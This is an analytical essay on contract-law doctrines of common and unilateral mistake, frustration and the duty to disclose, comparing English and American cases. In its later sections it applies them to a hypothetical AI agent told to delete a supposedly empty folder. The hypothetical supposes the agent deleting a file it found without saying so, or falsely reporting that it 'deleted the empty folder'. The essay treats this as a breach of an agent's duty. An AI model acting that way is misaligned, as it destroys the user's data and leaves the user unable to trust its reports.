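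Some of Lord Atkin's own reasoning supports the dissenters. He accepted that a five-year lease is different from a three-year one, and still more different from a lease of a few months. A service contract that the employer can end today seems to differ in much the same way from one with two years to run, and he conceded that this point had weight. He had also said that a sale is void if the buyer already owns the goods, and Lever already had the right to dismiss the two men when it paid them to leave. The answer must be that a right to dismiss someone has no effect until the employer uses it, so on 19 March both contracts were still in force for Lever to buy out.

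The figures give the majority a little support. When Bell and Snelling left at the end of April 1929, their contracts had 26 months to run, worth about £17,300 in salary to Bell and £13,000 to Snelling. Lever paid each of them more than one and a half times that amount. It may therefore have been paying for more than release from the contracts, such as a friendly departure during a merger, which it did get.

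A better defence of the result is that Lever took the risk. Capper (2009), in *Common Mistake in Contract Law*, asks whether Lever simply accepted the chance that it had no grounds for dismissing the men. An employer who settles with departing executives can look into their conduct first or make the payment conditional on it. An American court could reach the same result through section 154 without holding that a worthless contract and a valuable one are the same thing. Lord Atkin did hold this, which is harder to defend, and he gave no example of a mistake about quality that would pass his test. Later judges therefore had to guess how serious a mistake must be, though they knew a good deal about which mistakes were not serious enough.

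### Setting contracts aside on terms

For about fifty years, English courts could use equity to avoid the rule in *Bell*. English judges apply two bodies of rules, the common law and equity. Equity began in a separate court, the Court of Chancery, to correct injustices caused by the general rules, and its remedies are more flexible.

In *Solle v Butcher* (1950), a landlord let a flat for £250 a year. Its previous rent had been £140, but he had done substantial work on it, and he and the tenant both mistakenly believed that the work had freed the flat from rent control. Because of this mistake, the landlord didn't go through the formalities that would have let him lawfully raise the rent to reflect the work. The tenant sued, and the county court held that he owed only £140 a year and could recover what he had overpaid.

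Lord Justice Denning accepted that the lease was valid at common law, but held that a court could set it aside in equity if the shared misapprehension was "fundamental" and the party asking for relief was not at fault. The court granted the landlord rescission on terms that in effect let the tenant choose a new lease at the full rent the law allowed. The tenant could therefore keep his home, and neither side was bound by the £140 rent that had arisen by accident.

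Later courts used the power sparingly. In *Grist v Bailey* (1967), the parties to a sale of land wrongly believed that a protected tenant occupied it. Without one, the land was worth more than twice the price. The judge rescinded the sale but required the seller to offer the buyer a new contract at a proper price for vacant property. In 2000, the Court of Appeal heard a case in which a district council had agreed to a new ground rent because both parties were mistaken about events nearly thirty years earlier. The mistake cost the council more than £33,000 a year. One judge said that *Solle* could be "the passport to a just result", and the court upheld an order replacing the figure with the rent the parties should have agreed.

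### The Great Peace

In September 1999 the *Cape Providence* was carrying iron ore from Brazil to China when she suffered serious structural damage in the southern Indian Ocean. A salvage company, Tsavliris, agreed to help, but its tug needed five or six days to arrive from Singapore, and the *Cape Providence* might sink with her crew before then. Tsavliris asked its London brokers to find a merchant ship nearby. The brokers consulted Ocean Routes, a weather-forecasting service that receives reports of ships' positions, and it told them the *Great Peace* was the closest.

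Ocean Routes had the wrong position for the *Great Peace*. Its information put her about 35 miles from the damaged *Cape Providence* when the parties made their contract, but she was 410 miles away and would need about 39 hours to get there. Tsavliris had hired her at $16,500 a day for at least five days, with a cancellation fee equal to the five-day minimum. It learned the true distance within two hours of agreeing to the hire. It told its broker that it meant to cancel, but not until it knew whether a closer ship was available. Then the *Nordfarer* happened to pass the *Cape Providence*. Tsavliris hired her, cancelled the *Great Peace* and refused to pay anything, and the *Great Peace*'s owners sued for $82,500.

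Tsavliris argued that the contract was void under *Bell* or, failing that, that the court should rescind it under *Solle*. The Court of Appeal set out five conditions for a contract to be void for common mistake:

1. Both parties assume that a certain state of affairs exists.
2. Neither party has warranted, that is, promised, that it exists.
3. Neither party is at fault for the fact that it does not exist.
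4. Its non-existence makes performance of the contract impossible.
5. The state of affairs is the existence, or a vital attribute, of what one party is to provide, or else a circumstance without which the parties' venture cannot go ahead.

An Australian case from 1951 illustrates the second and third conditions. A government commission sold a wrecked oil tanker that it said lay on a named reef. The buyer fitted out an expensive salvage expedition, but there had never been a tanker there. The commission pleaded common mistake, but the High Court of Australia held that it had promised the tanker existed and so had broken its contract. The judges added that a party can't rely on a mistaken belief if it had no reasonable grounds for the belief and deliberately led the other side to share it.

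The Court of Appeal used "impossible" in a broad sense in the fourth condition. Read literally, the condition would be stricter than Lord Atkin's test, since a seller can still deliver an unsound horse. The court instead asked whether the parties could still carry out the essence of what they had agreed, even if they could perform the letter of it. In a case from the 1980s, for instance, a bank had guaranteed a customer's payments under a lease of four machines that turned out not to exist. The bank could have honoured the guarantee by paying, but the judge held the guarantee void because guaranteeing a lease of real machines is essentially different from guaranteeing a lease of machines that do not exist.

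According to Oxford University Press' *Guidance on reading cases*, a companion to a student casebook, impossibility in this sense seems to be a reformulation of Lord Atkin's test. But in one later case the judge treated the two as separate requirements. If other judges did the same, mistake would be even harder to prove than it was in 1931.

Tsavliris failed on the fourth condition. The trial judge had suggested that the ships could have steamed toward each other and met in about 22 hours. The Court of Appeal called this unrealistic, because the *Cape Providence* would have been moving away from the approaching tug. But the *Great Peace* would still have arrived in time to give several days of escort. The judges also relied on the fact that Tsavliris, after learning the truth, kept the ship on hire until a closer one turned up, so it plainly thought the ship was still of use. This kind of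 reaction is good evidence of how much a premise mattered. In the folder example, an agent could get similar evidence by telling the user about the file and seeing how the user responds.

The court then rejected *Solle* altogether. Lord Denning had relied on an 1867 case about a man who took a lease of a fishery that already belonged to him. The Court of Appeal found that this case established no general power to rescind unfair bargains, since Lord Atkin had treated the contract in it as void. In fifty years, no one had explained how a mistake could be "fundamental" enough for equity without being fundamental enough for the common law. In the cases that applied *Solle*, the mistake had made the contract a particularly bad bargain for one side. *Bell* had already established that this was not enough, so in the court's view *Solle* amounted to a ruling that *Bell* was wrong.

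The Court of Appeal ordinarily has to follow its own earlier decisions, and the judges admitted some doubt about whether they could abandon *Solle*. They concluded that they could, because it conflicted with a decision of the House of Lords. Capper, who would like the law to give more relief, agrees that they had to abandon it.

In 2022, a High Court judge observed that the plea of common mistake rarely succeeds, partly because the contract, or failing that the general law, usually allocates the risk to someone. The case was a trade mark dispute between an English and a French company, both called John Lobb. *Great Peace confirmed* (Hart and Saffer, 2022) reports that the judge treated the test from *The Great Peace* as settled. RPC's *Contractual allocation of risk and common mistake* explains that the wording of a 2008 agreement had already placed on one of the companies the risk of being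 wrong about who owned the marks.

### The barren cow in England

*Sherwood v. Walker* shows where American and English law differ. If a court found that the Walkers and Sherwood both believed Rose was barren, the Walkers would probably lose in America only on the question of who bore the risk.

In England the Walkers would probably lose at an earlier step. The farm manager could have handed over the cow the parties had agreed on, and Sherwood would have received what he bargained for in Lord Atkin's sense. Rose's case resembles Lord Atkin's example of the unsound horse, except that the horse was worth less than the parties believed and Rose was worth more. Morse's distinction between substance and quality came from *Kennedy v. Panama*, on which Lord Atkin also relied. But the Court of Appeal thought *Kennedy* gave Lord Atkin's test only weak support, and it endorsed an earlier judge's view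 that the contrast between substance and attributes is no longer useful.

The Walkers' best English precedent would be *Scott v Coulson* (1903), in which the owners of a life insurance policy sold it for little more than its surrender value. Neither side knew that the insured man had already died, which entitled the policy's owner to the full sum. The court let the sellers undo the sale. As in the Walkers' case, the property was worth far more than either party supposed, and the sellers could still hand it over. The Court of Appeal could explain the case only by treating a policy as fundamentally different once the insured has died. A cow in calf might likewise be fundamentally different from a barren one, but *Scott* is hard to square with *Bell*, and a judge today would be unlikely to extend it.

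Between 1950 and 2002, English law would have given the Walkers a third option. A judge who followed *Grist v Bailey* could have rescinded the sale on condition that they offer Rose to Sherwood at the price of a breeding cow. Sherwood could then have bought the animal he wanted at a fair price. Neither modern English law nor the Michigan decision of 1887 provides for this outcome.

An English court would also give more weight to the Walkers' own conduct. English law is stricter about carelessness than section 157 of the Restatement, because the Court of Appeal approved a rule that a party cannot rely on a common mistake if it had no reasonable grounds for its belief. The Walkers had some grounds, but they were breeders and had called the cattle only "probably" barren, so a court would question whether they had checked.

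Void and voidable contracts also have different consequences once a plea of mistake succeeds. Suppose that Sherwood had taken Rose home and sold her to an innocent neighbour before anyone noticed the pregnancy. If the first sale was void, Sherwood never owned her and generally had nothing to pass on, so the neighbour must give her back. If it was only voidable, the neighbour can usually keep her. When a contract is void, the disadvantaged party also cannot choose to go on with the bargain, and the judge cannot adjust its terms. English judges therefore have a good reason to find an operative mistake only rarely, and their test is probably strict partly because the remedy is so inflexible.

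### Certainty and relief

Lord Atkin rested his decision on the "paramount importance" of keeping contracts. People who want protection against unknown facts can ask for it in the contract, and he thought it dangerous for judges to add terms merely because they seem fairer. The argument is especially strong in commerce. The manager who hired out the *Great Peace* took the first call at half past three in the morning, and the ship changed course within hours. He needed to know that the hire was binding without asking how far away Tsavliris thought the ship was. The cancellation fee had also covered the possibility that Tsavliris would change its mind, so the Court of Appeal saw no injustice in making it pay.

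People seldom ask for protection against something they don't doubt, which weakens this argument. The landlord in Solle would have served his notices if he had thought rent control might apply. But a rule can still help people who never considered the point, because their lawyers can use it afterwards to work out who bears the loss. Lord Denning's approach made that hard to predict. In a 1969 case he released an insurer from a promise to pay £385 to a motorist whose policy it could have repudiated, on the ground that it would not be fair to hold the company to the deal.

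Capper's proposal is narrower. He accepts that there should be only one doctrine of common mistake, but wants it to make a contract voidable where the contract doesn't allocate the risk. A court would grant rescission only in exceptional cases, where the mistake was serious, the party seeking relief was not to blame for it, and performance would cause severe hardship. He concedes that this would make contracts somewhat less secure. The Court of Appeal also saw the attraction of a more flexible remedy and suggested that Parliament might provide one, as it did in 1943 for contracts that later events frustrate. The Oxford University Press guide cites a 1977 New Zealand statute as a more radical model.

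Capper thinks that in *Solle*, *Grist* and the insurance case, the party that won relief had arguably accepted the risk. The landlord in *Solle* was a surveyor, and could judge at least as well as his tenant whether rent control applied. If Capper is right, his own doctrine would have refused relief in most of the cases that made *Solle* famous. Judging by Epstein and Eastes's count, American courts don't often grant relief either, though they apply a looser test and treat the contract as voidable. The two systems may therefore differ more in their reasons than in how many contracts they undo, since both tend to leave a loss with the party that took the risk of it.

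The district council's ground rent case is harder to dismiss. Both sides had meant to work out the correct figure but had their facts wrong, and correcting it took nothing from the landlord that it had bargained for. Under *The Great Peace*, the council would have had trouble showing that performance was impossible, because it is possible to pay too much rent. For a case like that, Capper's change seems justified despite its drawbacks.

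## What difference does it make that the premise was false from the start?

In 1902, people hired rooms along London streets to watch Edward VII's coronation processions, planned for 26 and 27 June. On 24 June the King's doctors decided to operate on him, and the processions did not take place on those days. Hirers and owners went to court over who should pay for the rooms. Some had made their contracts before the decision to operate and others after, so the cases show how much the timing of a premise's failure matters.

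According to the King's Bench Division's *Griffith v. Brymer* (1903), the doctors decided at about ten in the morning to operate. At eleven, Murray Griffith agreed to take a room in St James's Street and handed over a cheque for £100. Neither he nor the owner's agents knew about the decision. Mr Justice Wright held that the contract was void because both sides had wrongly supposed that nothing had happened to make performance impossible, and this mistake went to the root of the matter. Griffith got his £100 back.

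C. S. Henry had made his contract four days earlier, after seeing a notice in the window of Paul Krell's flat in Pall Mall. By letters of 20 June he took the flat for the daytime of both procession days at £75. He paid £25 and promised the other £50 on the 24th. The letters didn't mention the coronation. When Krell sued for the £50, Lord Justice Vaughan Williams held in *Krell v Henry* (Court of Appeal, 1903) that the processions were still the foundation of the contract, because both men knew what the flat was for. The contract had been valid when Henry made it, but the cancellation of the processions released both sides from anything they had still to do.

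Vaughan Williams contrasted Krell's case with that of a man who hires a cab to Epsom on Derby Day for £10. If the race is called off, the man must still pay, because any other cab would have done as well and the race was only his own reason for going. But Krell had offered the flat, and Henry had taken it, for its position on the route. Griffith's room was also hired for its position. The two contracts were made on different dates, and for about forty years that difference decided what happened to money already paid.

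### Money already paid

Henry first claimed his £25 deposit back, and the trial judge awarded it to him. He abandoned the claim on appeal, so the Court of Appeal didn't have to decide whether such payments were recoverable until the next year, in *Chandler v. Webster* (1904). The hirer of another room had agreed to pay about £141 and had paid £100 before the procession was cancelled. The court refused to order the £100 returned and held that he still owed the other £41, because it had fallen due before the cancellation.

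Woodward, in *The Law Of Quasi Contracts*, reprints the reasoning of Lord Collins, the presiding judge. A contract that a later event makes impossible to perform remains good up to that point, so whatever the parties have already done under it stands, and they are released only from the rest. Collins accepted that the money would have to be returned if the contract were "wiped out altogether". Griffith's contract was, because it was void from the start. If he had made the same agreement and paid at nine o'clock that morning, two hours earlier, he would have lost his £100.

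The date also affected whether Henry owed the remaining £50. He had all of 24 June to pay it, and the public announcement of the postponement came that morning, before Krell had any right to sue. If Henry had promised to pay on the 23rd, he would probably have owed the money despite the postponement.

Collins conceded that the rule was somewhat arbitrary but argued that time had passed, both parties might have changed their positions, and a court couldn't work out exactly what each deserved. Woodward replied that a contract to pay £141 for the use of a room had become a contract to pay £100 for nothing. He thought an owner who wanted to keep the money should have to prove that returning it would be unjust. The best argument he could find for the result was that a hirer who pays in advance accepts the risk of postponement. But Griffith also paid in advance, and Wright did not treat him as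 having accepted any risk.

The House of Lords abandoned the rule in 1942. In July 1939 a Leeds manufacturer had agreed to make textile machinery for a Polish company for £4,800 and deliver it to the port of Gdynia. The buyer paid £1,000, and in September the Germans occupied the port. *Fibrosa Spolka Akcyjna v. Fairbairn Lawson Combe Barbour, Ld* (1943) allowed the buyer to recover the £1,000 because it had received none of the performance it had paid for. It did not matter that the contract had been valid in July. This solved Chandler's problem but was hard on the manufacturer, which said it had already done considerable work on the machines.

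Parliament dealt with that problem in the *Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943*. A party can recover money paid before the contract ended, but a court may let the recipient keep some of it to cover expenses. The Act applies to contracts that have "become impossible of performance" or been otherwise frustrated, so it doesn't help a party to a contract that was void from the start. In 1904 the timing rule favoured a hirer whose premise was already false. Today, an owner who had spent £40 putting seats in the room would prefer the procession to have become impossible after the contract was made, because a court could then take that expense into account.

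### Four sections of the Restatement

American law also separates the two situations, though less completely. The Restatement deals with later events in section 261, on impracticability, and section 265, on frustration. Impracticability protects the party whose side of the contract has become difficult to perform. The leading English example, from 1863, is the owner of a music hall that burned down before the concerts he had rented it out for. Frustration protects a party like Henry, who can easily pay but would get nothing he wanted in return.

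Under both sections, the event must upset a basic assumption. *When Contract's Basic Assumptions Fail* (Dagan and Somech, 2021) illustrates this with a manufacturer of industrial equipment during the coronavirus crisis. If the state prohibits the manufacturer from operating, a shared assumption has failed, since both parties took it for granted that production would be lawful. If the state only imposes conditions that make production more expensive, the manufacturer may lose money on the contract, but the parties had no shared assumption about its profits.

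Section 266 covers impracticability and frustration that already exist when the parties make the contract. *Mutual Mistake or Excuse* (Crespi, 2018) sets out its wording next to that of section 152. The wording is close to that of the sections on later events, but the test applies on the day of the contract, as it does for mistake.

| | Section 152 (mutual mistake) | Section 266 (existing impracticability or frustration) | Sections 261 and 265 (later events) |
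|---|---|---|---|
| When must the premise be false? | When the parties contract | When the parties contract | After they contract |
| Did a duty arise? | Yes, until the contract is avoided | No | Yes, but the event discharges it |
| Who ends the contract? | The party harmed, if it chooses | Nobody needs to, since that party never had the duty | Nobody needs to, since the event ends that party's duty |
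| How serious must the effect be? | Material effect on the exchange | Performance impracticable, or main purpose substantially frustrated | The same as section 266 |
| What about the party's knowledge? | Ordinary carelessness is no bar | The party had no reason to know the fact | The court considers whether the party should have guarded against the event |

The choice section 152 gives has practical value. Suppose Griffith, on hearing the news, had still wanted the room to watch the crowds. Under section 152 he could have kept it, but in England he couldn't have insisted on it because the contract was void. Henry would have been no better off, because frustration in English law releases both sides whether or not they want to be released. Vaughan Williams thought that if the King had died before the coronation, a hirer couldn't have demanded the rooms on the named days.

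The last row of the table is less settled. Crespi says that mistake and section 266 both require the party seeking relief to be blameless for not knowing the fact. Section 266 states that requirement, but section 152 does not, and under section 157 ordinary carelessness does not bar relief. A house buyer who never thought to ask about the drains may therefore succeed under section 152 and fail under section 266.

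For later events, the test is whether the parties could have foreseen them. Vaughan Williams asked whether the event "was or might have been anticipated and guarded against". He didn't apply this strictly, and he cited cases in which courts had released parties after delays at sea, a danger any shipowner could anticipate. His colleague Lord Justice Romer doubted whether Henry should win at all, since the parties might well have had in mind that a procession could be put off, but he gave way on what he regarded as a question of fact. Foreseeing a risk is different from finding out a fact. Henry could have thought about the King's health and asked for a refund clause, but he couldn't have discovered the decision to operate, because it hadn't been made on 20 June.

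### Where sections 152 and 266 overlap

Griffith's case would fit both sections. The processions were a basic assumption, his main purpose in hiring the room had already failed, and the exchange was badly one-sided, because the owner would have received £100 for a room worth very little without the view. The official comment to section 266 says that many cases will also qualify under the rules on mistake, and that the party entitled to relief may choose either ground.

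Other cases fit only one doctrine. The Walkers could not have used section 266 to recover their cow, because handing Rose over was not difficult and selling her did not frustrate their purpose. Mistake, however, covers a party who has unknowingly sold something too cheaply. The Court of Appeal noticed the same difference in English law in *The Great Peace*. It observed that a test based on losing the benefit of a contract might not be adequate for mistake, because some contracts had been void even though their subject turned out to be worth more than anyone thought.

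The Restatement also suggests dividing the cases by whether one party gains what the other loses. According to a comment to section 152, a mistake should ordinarily affect both parties in this way, and courts should leave hardship with no matching gain to impracticability and frustration. For example, a builder might agree to dig a tunnel through what both sides believe is clay but is in fact granite. The builder's costs multiply, while the customer gets the same tunnel at the same price. Under the comment, the builder should normally rely on section 266.

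Crespi finds weak support for this division. The claim in the case behind the drafters' illustration failed because only one party was mistaken, if either was, not because the mistake affected only one party. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected the idea that the mistake must affect both parties. But courts often repeat another part of the comment, which calls for an imbalance so severe that it would be unfair to hold the party to the contract. That requirement makes section 152 harder to satisfy and brings it closer to section 266.

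Crespi concludes that a party who could use either section 152 or section 266 will usually do slightly better arguing mistake under section 152. He found no case in which a court had accepted one argument and rejected the other, so he is comparing the wording of the rules more than their results. In 2017 a Pennsylvania court upheld a claim of mutual mistake while remarking that the facts looked more like impracticability. Farnsworth thought that courts are readier to make a party bear the risk of a mistake than the risk of a later event. That difference matters less to the choice between these two sections, because both concern facts that already exist when the contract is made.

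### Which fact, and on which day?

Griffith's belief was about the future, since he made the hire on Tuesday and expected a procession on Thursday. Wright treated it as a mistake about the present by asking whether anything had already happened to prevent the procession. Taken far enough, his method would turn many failed predictions into mistakes, because their causes often exist before anyone signs. The King was already unwell when Henry wrote his letter on 20 June. If the illness had been the important fact, Henry's contract might also have been void.

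Neither side in *Krell* argued this. The better answer is that an ill king might still have recovered in time, and the procession became impossible only when the doctors decided to operate. On this view, a belief about a future event is false from the start only if the event was already impossible when the parties made the contract.

*Amalgamated Investment v John Walker*, an English case from the 1970s, tested that approach on events two days apart. A property company agreed to buy a London warehouse for £1.71 million to redevelop it. The company had asked whether the building was listed, meaning officially protected for its architectural or historic interest, and the sellers had truthfully said no. The parties signed on 25 September 1973. The next day the government wrote that it had selected the building for listing, and the listing took effect on the 27th. Without permission to redevelop,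 the warehouse was worth about £1.5 million less.

Officials had chosen the building for listing before the buyers signed the contract, much as the doctors had made their decision before Griffith handed over his cheque. But the Court of Appeal treated the date of the formal listing as decisive, so the buyers had made no mistake when they signed on 25 September. It also rejected frustration, because anyone who buys an old building for redevelopment takes the risk that it will be listed. If the listing had come two days earlier, the buyers could have shown a mistake, but the sellers would still have argued that the buyers bore the risk of it.

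In *Simkin v Blank* (2012), it was difficult to describe the fact at issue. Steven Simkin and Laura Blank divided their property when they divorced in 2006. He kept an investment account with Bernard Madoff, valued at $5.4 million, and paid her a sum that reflected its value. In December 2008, Madoff's business turned out to be a fraud that used new customers' money to pay earlier ones. Simkin asked the courts to revise the settlement, arguing that the account had never existed.

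New York's highest court dismissed his claim. It reasoned that the account had existed, since Simkin could withdraw money from it and had done so, and it compared him to someone whose asset loses value after a divorce. That fairly describes what the account was worth to him in 2006, when he could apparently have cashed it in, but the investments shown on his statements were already fictitious then. If the parties' basic assumption was that Madoff held real securities for him, it was false on the day they signed. The court probably described the case this way partly because of the trouble that would follow if former spouses could reopen settlements whenever an investment failed.

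In 1980, a federal court in Pennsylvania took a much broader view of what counts as a mistake about a present fact. The aluminium company Alcoa had signed a long-term contract with a price formula tied to an index of industrial prices, and its electricity costs later rose much faster than the index. The court treated the belief that the index was suitable as a mistake about an existing fact, and granted relief for mistake, impracticability and frustration. That reasoning leaves little of the rule that a mistaken prediction is not grounds for relief. An investor whose rents had failed to rise could equally say that he was mistaken about the building's present ability to produce higher rents.

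### A promise that the thing exists

When a premise is false from the start, one party may still be liable for having promised that it was true. *Couturier v Hastie* (1856) concerned a cargo of corn shipped to England. When the sale was made, neither the buyer nor the sellers knew that the corn had overheated and that the ship's captain had already sold it at Tunis. The sellers claimed the price anyway, arguing that the buyer had in effect bought the risks of the voyage along with the corn. The House of Lords held that the contract was for the corn itself, so the buyer owed nothing because there was no corn left to sell.

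The Sale of Goods Act 1893 turned this into a general rule. Under section 6, a contract for specific goods is void if the goods had perished without the seller's knowledge when the parties made it. Judge Chalmers, who drafted the Act, thought the rule could rest either on mutual mistake or on impossibility of performance. But the House of Lords had decided the case by asking what the buyer had agreed to pay for. It did not need to decide whether the sellers had promised that the corn existed, because nobody was claiming damages from them.

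In *McRae v Commonwealth Disposals Commission* (1951), the buyer of an oil tanker that had never existed claimed damages from the commission that sold it. If the contract had been void for mistake, as the commission argued, the buyer could have recovered the price but not the much greater cost of the salvage expedition. The High Court of Australia found that the commission had promised that the tanker existed, and held it liable for the cost of the wasted expedition.

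The leading judgment in *McRae* went further and doubted whether common mistake was a separate doctrine. The judges thought the effect of an impossibility depended on what the contract, properly interpreted, required, whether the impossibility existed at the time of the contract or arose later. The English Court of Appeal accepted the result but kept the doctrine for cases in which the contract leaves a gap. It explained that such gaps are less common for existing facts. Often neither party is responsible for events that upset a contract later, but if the parties agree to something already impossible, one of them is much more likely to have taken responsibility for its being possible, as a seller does by offering a tanker on a named reef.

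### Is the line arbitrary?

Some writers see no good reason for separate rules on mistake and frustration. *Mistakes, Changed Circumstances and Intent* (Kim, 2008) quotes Andrew Kull, who called the two doctrines "two names for the same problem". In each, the parties relied on something that wasn't so and didn't say who should bear the loss. Lord Atkin had already proposed a common standard in *Bell*, under which a court asks whether the true facts, present or future, destroy the identity of what the parties contracted for. Lord Thankerton agreed with him about the result but thought the frustration cases had no bearing on mistake.

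*Reality and Illusion*, the introduction to a set of Open Casebook teaching materials, makes the fullest case against the distinction. It argues that if today's conditions determine tomorrow's weather, perfect meteorology would make a statement about whether it will rain tomorrow like one about whether it is raining now. It concedes that the two feel different. The casebook explains the separate rules partly by history. Nineteenth-century judges had in mind sales that were completed quickly and saw little reason to rescue people from their mistakes, while the twentieth century brought long contracts in which much could go wrong. The casebook proposes treating both kinds of failure like accidents and putting the cost on whoever could best have prevented the problem, insured against it or warned the other side.

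The argument from the weather proves too little, because nobody can forecast the weather perfectly, but a person who wants to know whether it is raining can look out of the window. Similarly, a house buyer can have the drains inspected before signing, but no inspection will show whether the street will flood in three years. The buyer can only insure against the flood or bargain for a clause that covers it. A court that is slower to excuse errors about existing facts gives people a reason to check them, which fits the observations of Farnsworth and the Court of Appeal that parties more often bear the risk of such errors.

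But some existing facts are much easier to check than others. The Walkers could have asked a vet to examine Rose, whereas Griffith would have had to find out about a medical decision made in a palace an hour earlier. The timing is uncertain, though, because the judgment in *Krell* puts the public announcement "early on the morning of the 24th", which is hard to reconcile with a decision to operate at about ten. If the announcement came before eleven, Griffith could perhaps have learned of the decision in the street, but Wright asked only whether the parties knew of it.

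Checking can also be a waste of effort. Dagan and Somech summarise economic work by Eric Rasmusen and Ian Ayres, who distinguish information that makes the parties better off overall from information that only moves money between them. Learning that the drains leak may prevent damage, so the law should encourage it, usually by refusing rescission. Learning privately that a stone on a jeweller's counter is a diamond may only help one side get a better price. If such information is easy to get, the analysis supports rescission, because that removes the reward for seeking it. So the ease of checking a present fact can be a reason to grant relief as well as to refuse it.

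So the date is useful evidence of what each party could have done, but it is better to ask that question directly. In *Chandler*, the court gave the date too much weight. The hirer was no better able than Griffith to learn that the King would need an operation, yet he lost £100 because he had paid sooner.

The same is true of the folder example. If the file was already in "Q3 Drafts" when the user gave the instruction, the user would have seen it by opening the folder first. If a colleague saved the file afterwards, only someone who looked again just before deleting the folder would have found it.

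## What if only one side is mistaken, or there is no bargain?

In the folder example, the user believes that "Q3 Drafts" is empty. If an agent deletes the folder without looking inside, the user and the agent arguably share the error, much as the assessors in the Ford case adopted Ford's mistake by relying on its statement. But an agent can quickly list the folder's contents, and once it has, only the user is mistaken. The same can happen with human agents, who are often hired because they know more than the people they work for. Mutual mistake covers only errors that both sides make, so it may be the wrong rule to borrow for instructions.

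The law has different rules for contracts in which only one party is mistaken, and still others for gifts and wills, where the recipient gives nothing in return.

### One mistaken party

Under section 153 of the Restatement, a party who alone was mistaken must meet the same requirements as under section 152, including that it does not bear the risk. It must also prove either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, or that the other party had reason to know of the mistake or was at fault in causing it.

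The Restatement illustrates unconscionability with a builder who bids $150,000 for a job after accidentally leaving out a $50,000 item. The owner has no reason to suspect an error and accepts. The builder will lose $20,000 on the job instead of making the $30,000 he expected. A court may release him if it finds that holding him to the price would be unconscionable. His case would be easier if every rival bid had been near $200,000, because the owner would then have had reason to know that something was wrong, or if the owner's drawings had left out the item.

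These extra conditions protect an owner who made no error and may have turned other builders away. An owner who guessed the truth and hurried to accept has a much weaker claim to that protection.

If the folder instruction were a contract, the user could easily show that the other side had reason to know of the mistake, since an agent that can list a folder can see what is in it. So the user wouldn't have to prove that losing the file was unconscionable, but would still have to show that the instruction rested on a basic assumption that the folder was empty.

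English law gives a mistaken party much less help, because the mistake has to concern a term of the contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) traces this rule to *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a farmer showed a racehorse trainer's manager a sample of new oats. The trainer agreed to buy them, then refused because he had wanted old ones. The judges ordered a new trial, in which the jury had to decide what the farmer knew. They said he could keep quiet and hold the trainer to the purchase if he knew only that the trainer thought the oats were old, but not if he knew that the trainer thought the contract promised old oats.

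In a 2008 English case, two companies were settling a claim for demurrage, the charge for keeping a ship too long. The claimant's employee thought the ship had finished unloading on 13 October 2006, when it had finished on 24 October, so he asked for too little. The other side's employee noticed and said nothing. The court upheld the settlement because the date of unloading was not one of its terms. Under section 153, the claimant would have had a better argument, since the other side knew about the error and the date determined the sum. An American court might still have made the claimant bear the risk, because the error about the date was its own.

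The English rule would give a strange result in the folder example. "It is empty" reads more like the user's reason for the request than a term of anything, just as the trainer's belief about the oats was his reason for buying. An agent in the farmer's position could therefore see the file, delete it and say nothing. Nobody would hire an assistant that was free to do that. The rule makes sense for the farmer because the trainer knew he was dealing with someone who wanted to sell oats.

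### When silence counts as a false statement

Section 161 of the Restatement deals with people who know a fact and don't mention it. Their silence is equivalent to saying that the fact does not exist, but only in four situations:

1. They know that something they said earlier will mislead the other person unless they add the fact.
2. They know that the fact would correct the other person's mistake about a basic assumption, and keeping quiet would fall short of good faith and fair dealing.
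3. They know that the fact would correct the other person's mistake about what a written agreement contains or does.
4. The other person is entitled to know the fact because of a relation of trust and confidence between them.

The usual consequence is that the person kept in the dark can avoid the contract for misrepresentation, as if the other had lied.

Most disputes between buyers and sellers depend on good faith and fair dealing. A seller who knows that termites have eaten through the beams of a house generally has to tell a buyer who doesn't know, but a buyer who has worked out that a field will soon be worth much more generally doesn't have to tell the owner. The rule on trust and confidence doesn't require a judge to decide what counts as fair dealing in a particular market. A solicitor who buys a field from a client can't stay silent about its prospects just because any other buyer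 could.

An agent ordinarily has a relationship of trust with its principal, and agency law gives the agent a duty to inform the principal. If the same standard applied to the folder, an agent that found the file and deleted it without saying so would in effect have told the user that there was no file. The user's statement that the folder was empty would not excuse the agent, because the agent could have corrected that error. Reporting that it had "deleted the empty folder" would be worse, because the report would be explicitly false.

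But section 161 applies only to facts a person knows. It doesn't cover an agent that deletes the folder without looking, even if looking would have taken a second. In that case the user would have to rely on the wider phrase in section 153, "reason to know".

### Information that someone paid to find

The law tolerates buyers who stay silent about what they know, though honest people often find this distasteful. Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, gave the best-known explanation. Information about what things are worth helps people put them to better use, but it can be expensive to get. A mining company may spend heavily on surveys before it finds a farm with ore underneath. If the company had to tell the farmer about the ore before buying the land, the farmer would raise the price and take most of the gain, and the company would have little reason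 to survey. A right to stay silent works like a property right in the information and rewards the company for its search, somewhat as a patent rewards an inventor.

The argument applies only to information that people make an effort to acquire. Someone who lives in a house learns about its termites without trying, so a duty to disclose them won't stop sellers from finding out, and it will save every buyer the cost of an inspection. Kronman thought courts should usually decide by the kind of information involved, because it would be costly and difficult to establish in each case how someone learned a fact.

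*Laidlaw v. Organ*, decided by the United States Supreme Court in 1817, is the standard example. In February 1815 a merchant in New Orleans heard before most people that a treaty had ended the war with Britain, which meant tobacco exports could resume. He bought a large quantity of tobacco from a firm that hadn't heard, and the price soon rose 30 to 50 per cent. Chief Justice Marshall held that the merchant did not have to share the news but must not mislead the seller.

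The case is a rather weak example for the theory. The public was about to learn of the treaty anyway, so the merchant's early knowledge mostly moved money from the seller to him, and there is little sign that he had spent much to get it. The cost of information also doesn't always justify silence. Craswell (2006) points out that product liability law often imposes a "duty to warn" on manufacturers, even though a manufacturer may have spent a good deal on the tests that revealed the danger.

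Kronman's reasoning applies even less to someone hired to serve the mistaken party. The mining company needs to buy the land cheaply to recover the cost of its surveys, because the farmer hasn't paid for them. A surveyor hired by the farmer to value the land is already paid a fee. If he finds the ore and doesn't tell the farmer, the farmer doesn't get the information he paid for. A surveyor who thinks the fee is too low can ask for more or refuse the job.

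The folder example is simpler still, because the agent learns about the file with almost no effort, by listing the user's own folder with access the user gave it. No one would stop making or using AI agents because the agents had to mention such files. The company may have spent enormous sums developing the agent, but it recovers them by charging for the service, which is worth more to users if the agent tells them what it finds.

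An agent may have other reasons for keeping a fact from its principal. For example, a lawyer may know something relevant because another client told her in confidence. Her silence protects that client rather than rewarding her for research.

### Trades that nobody looked at

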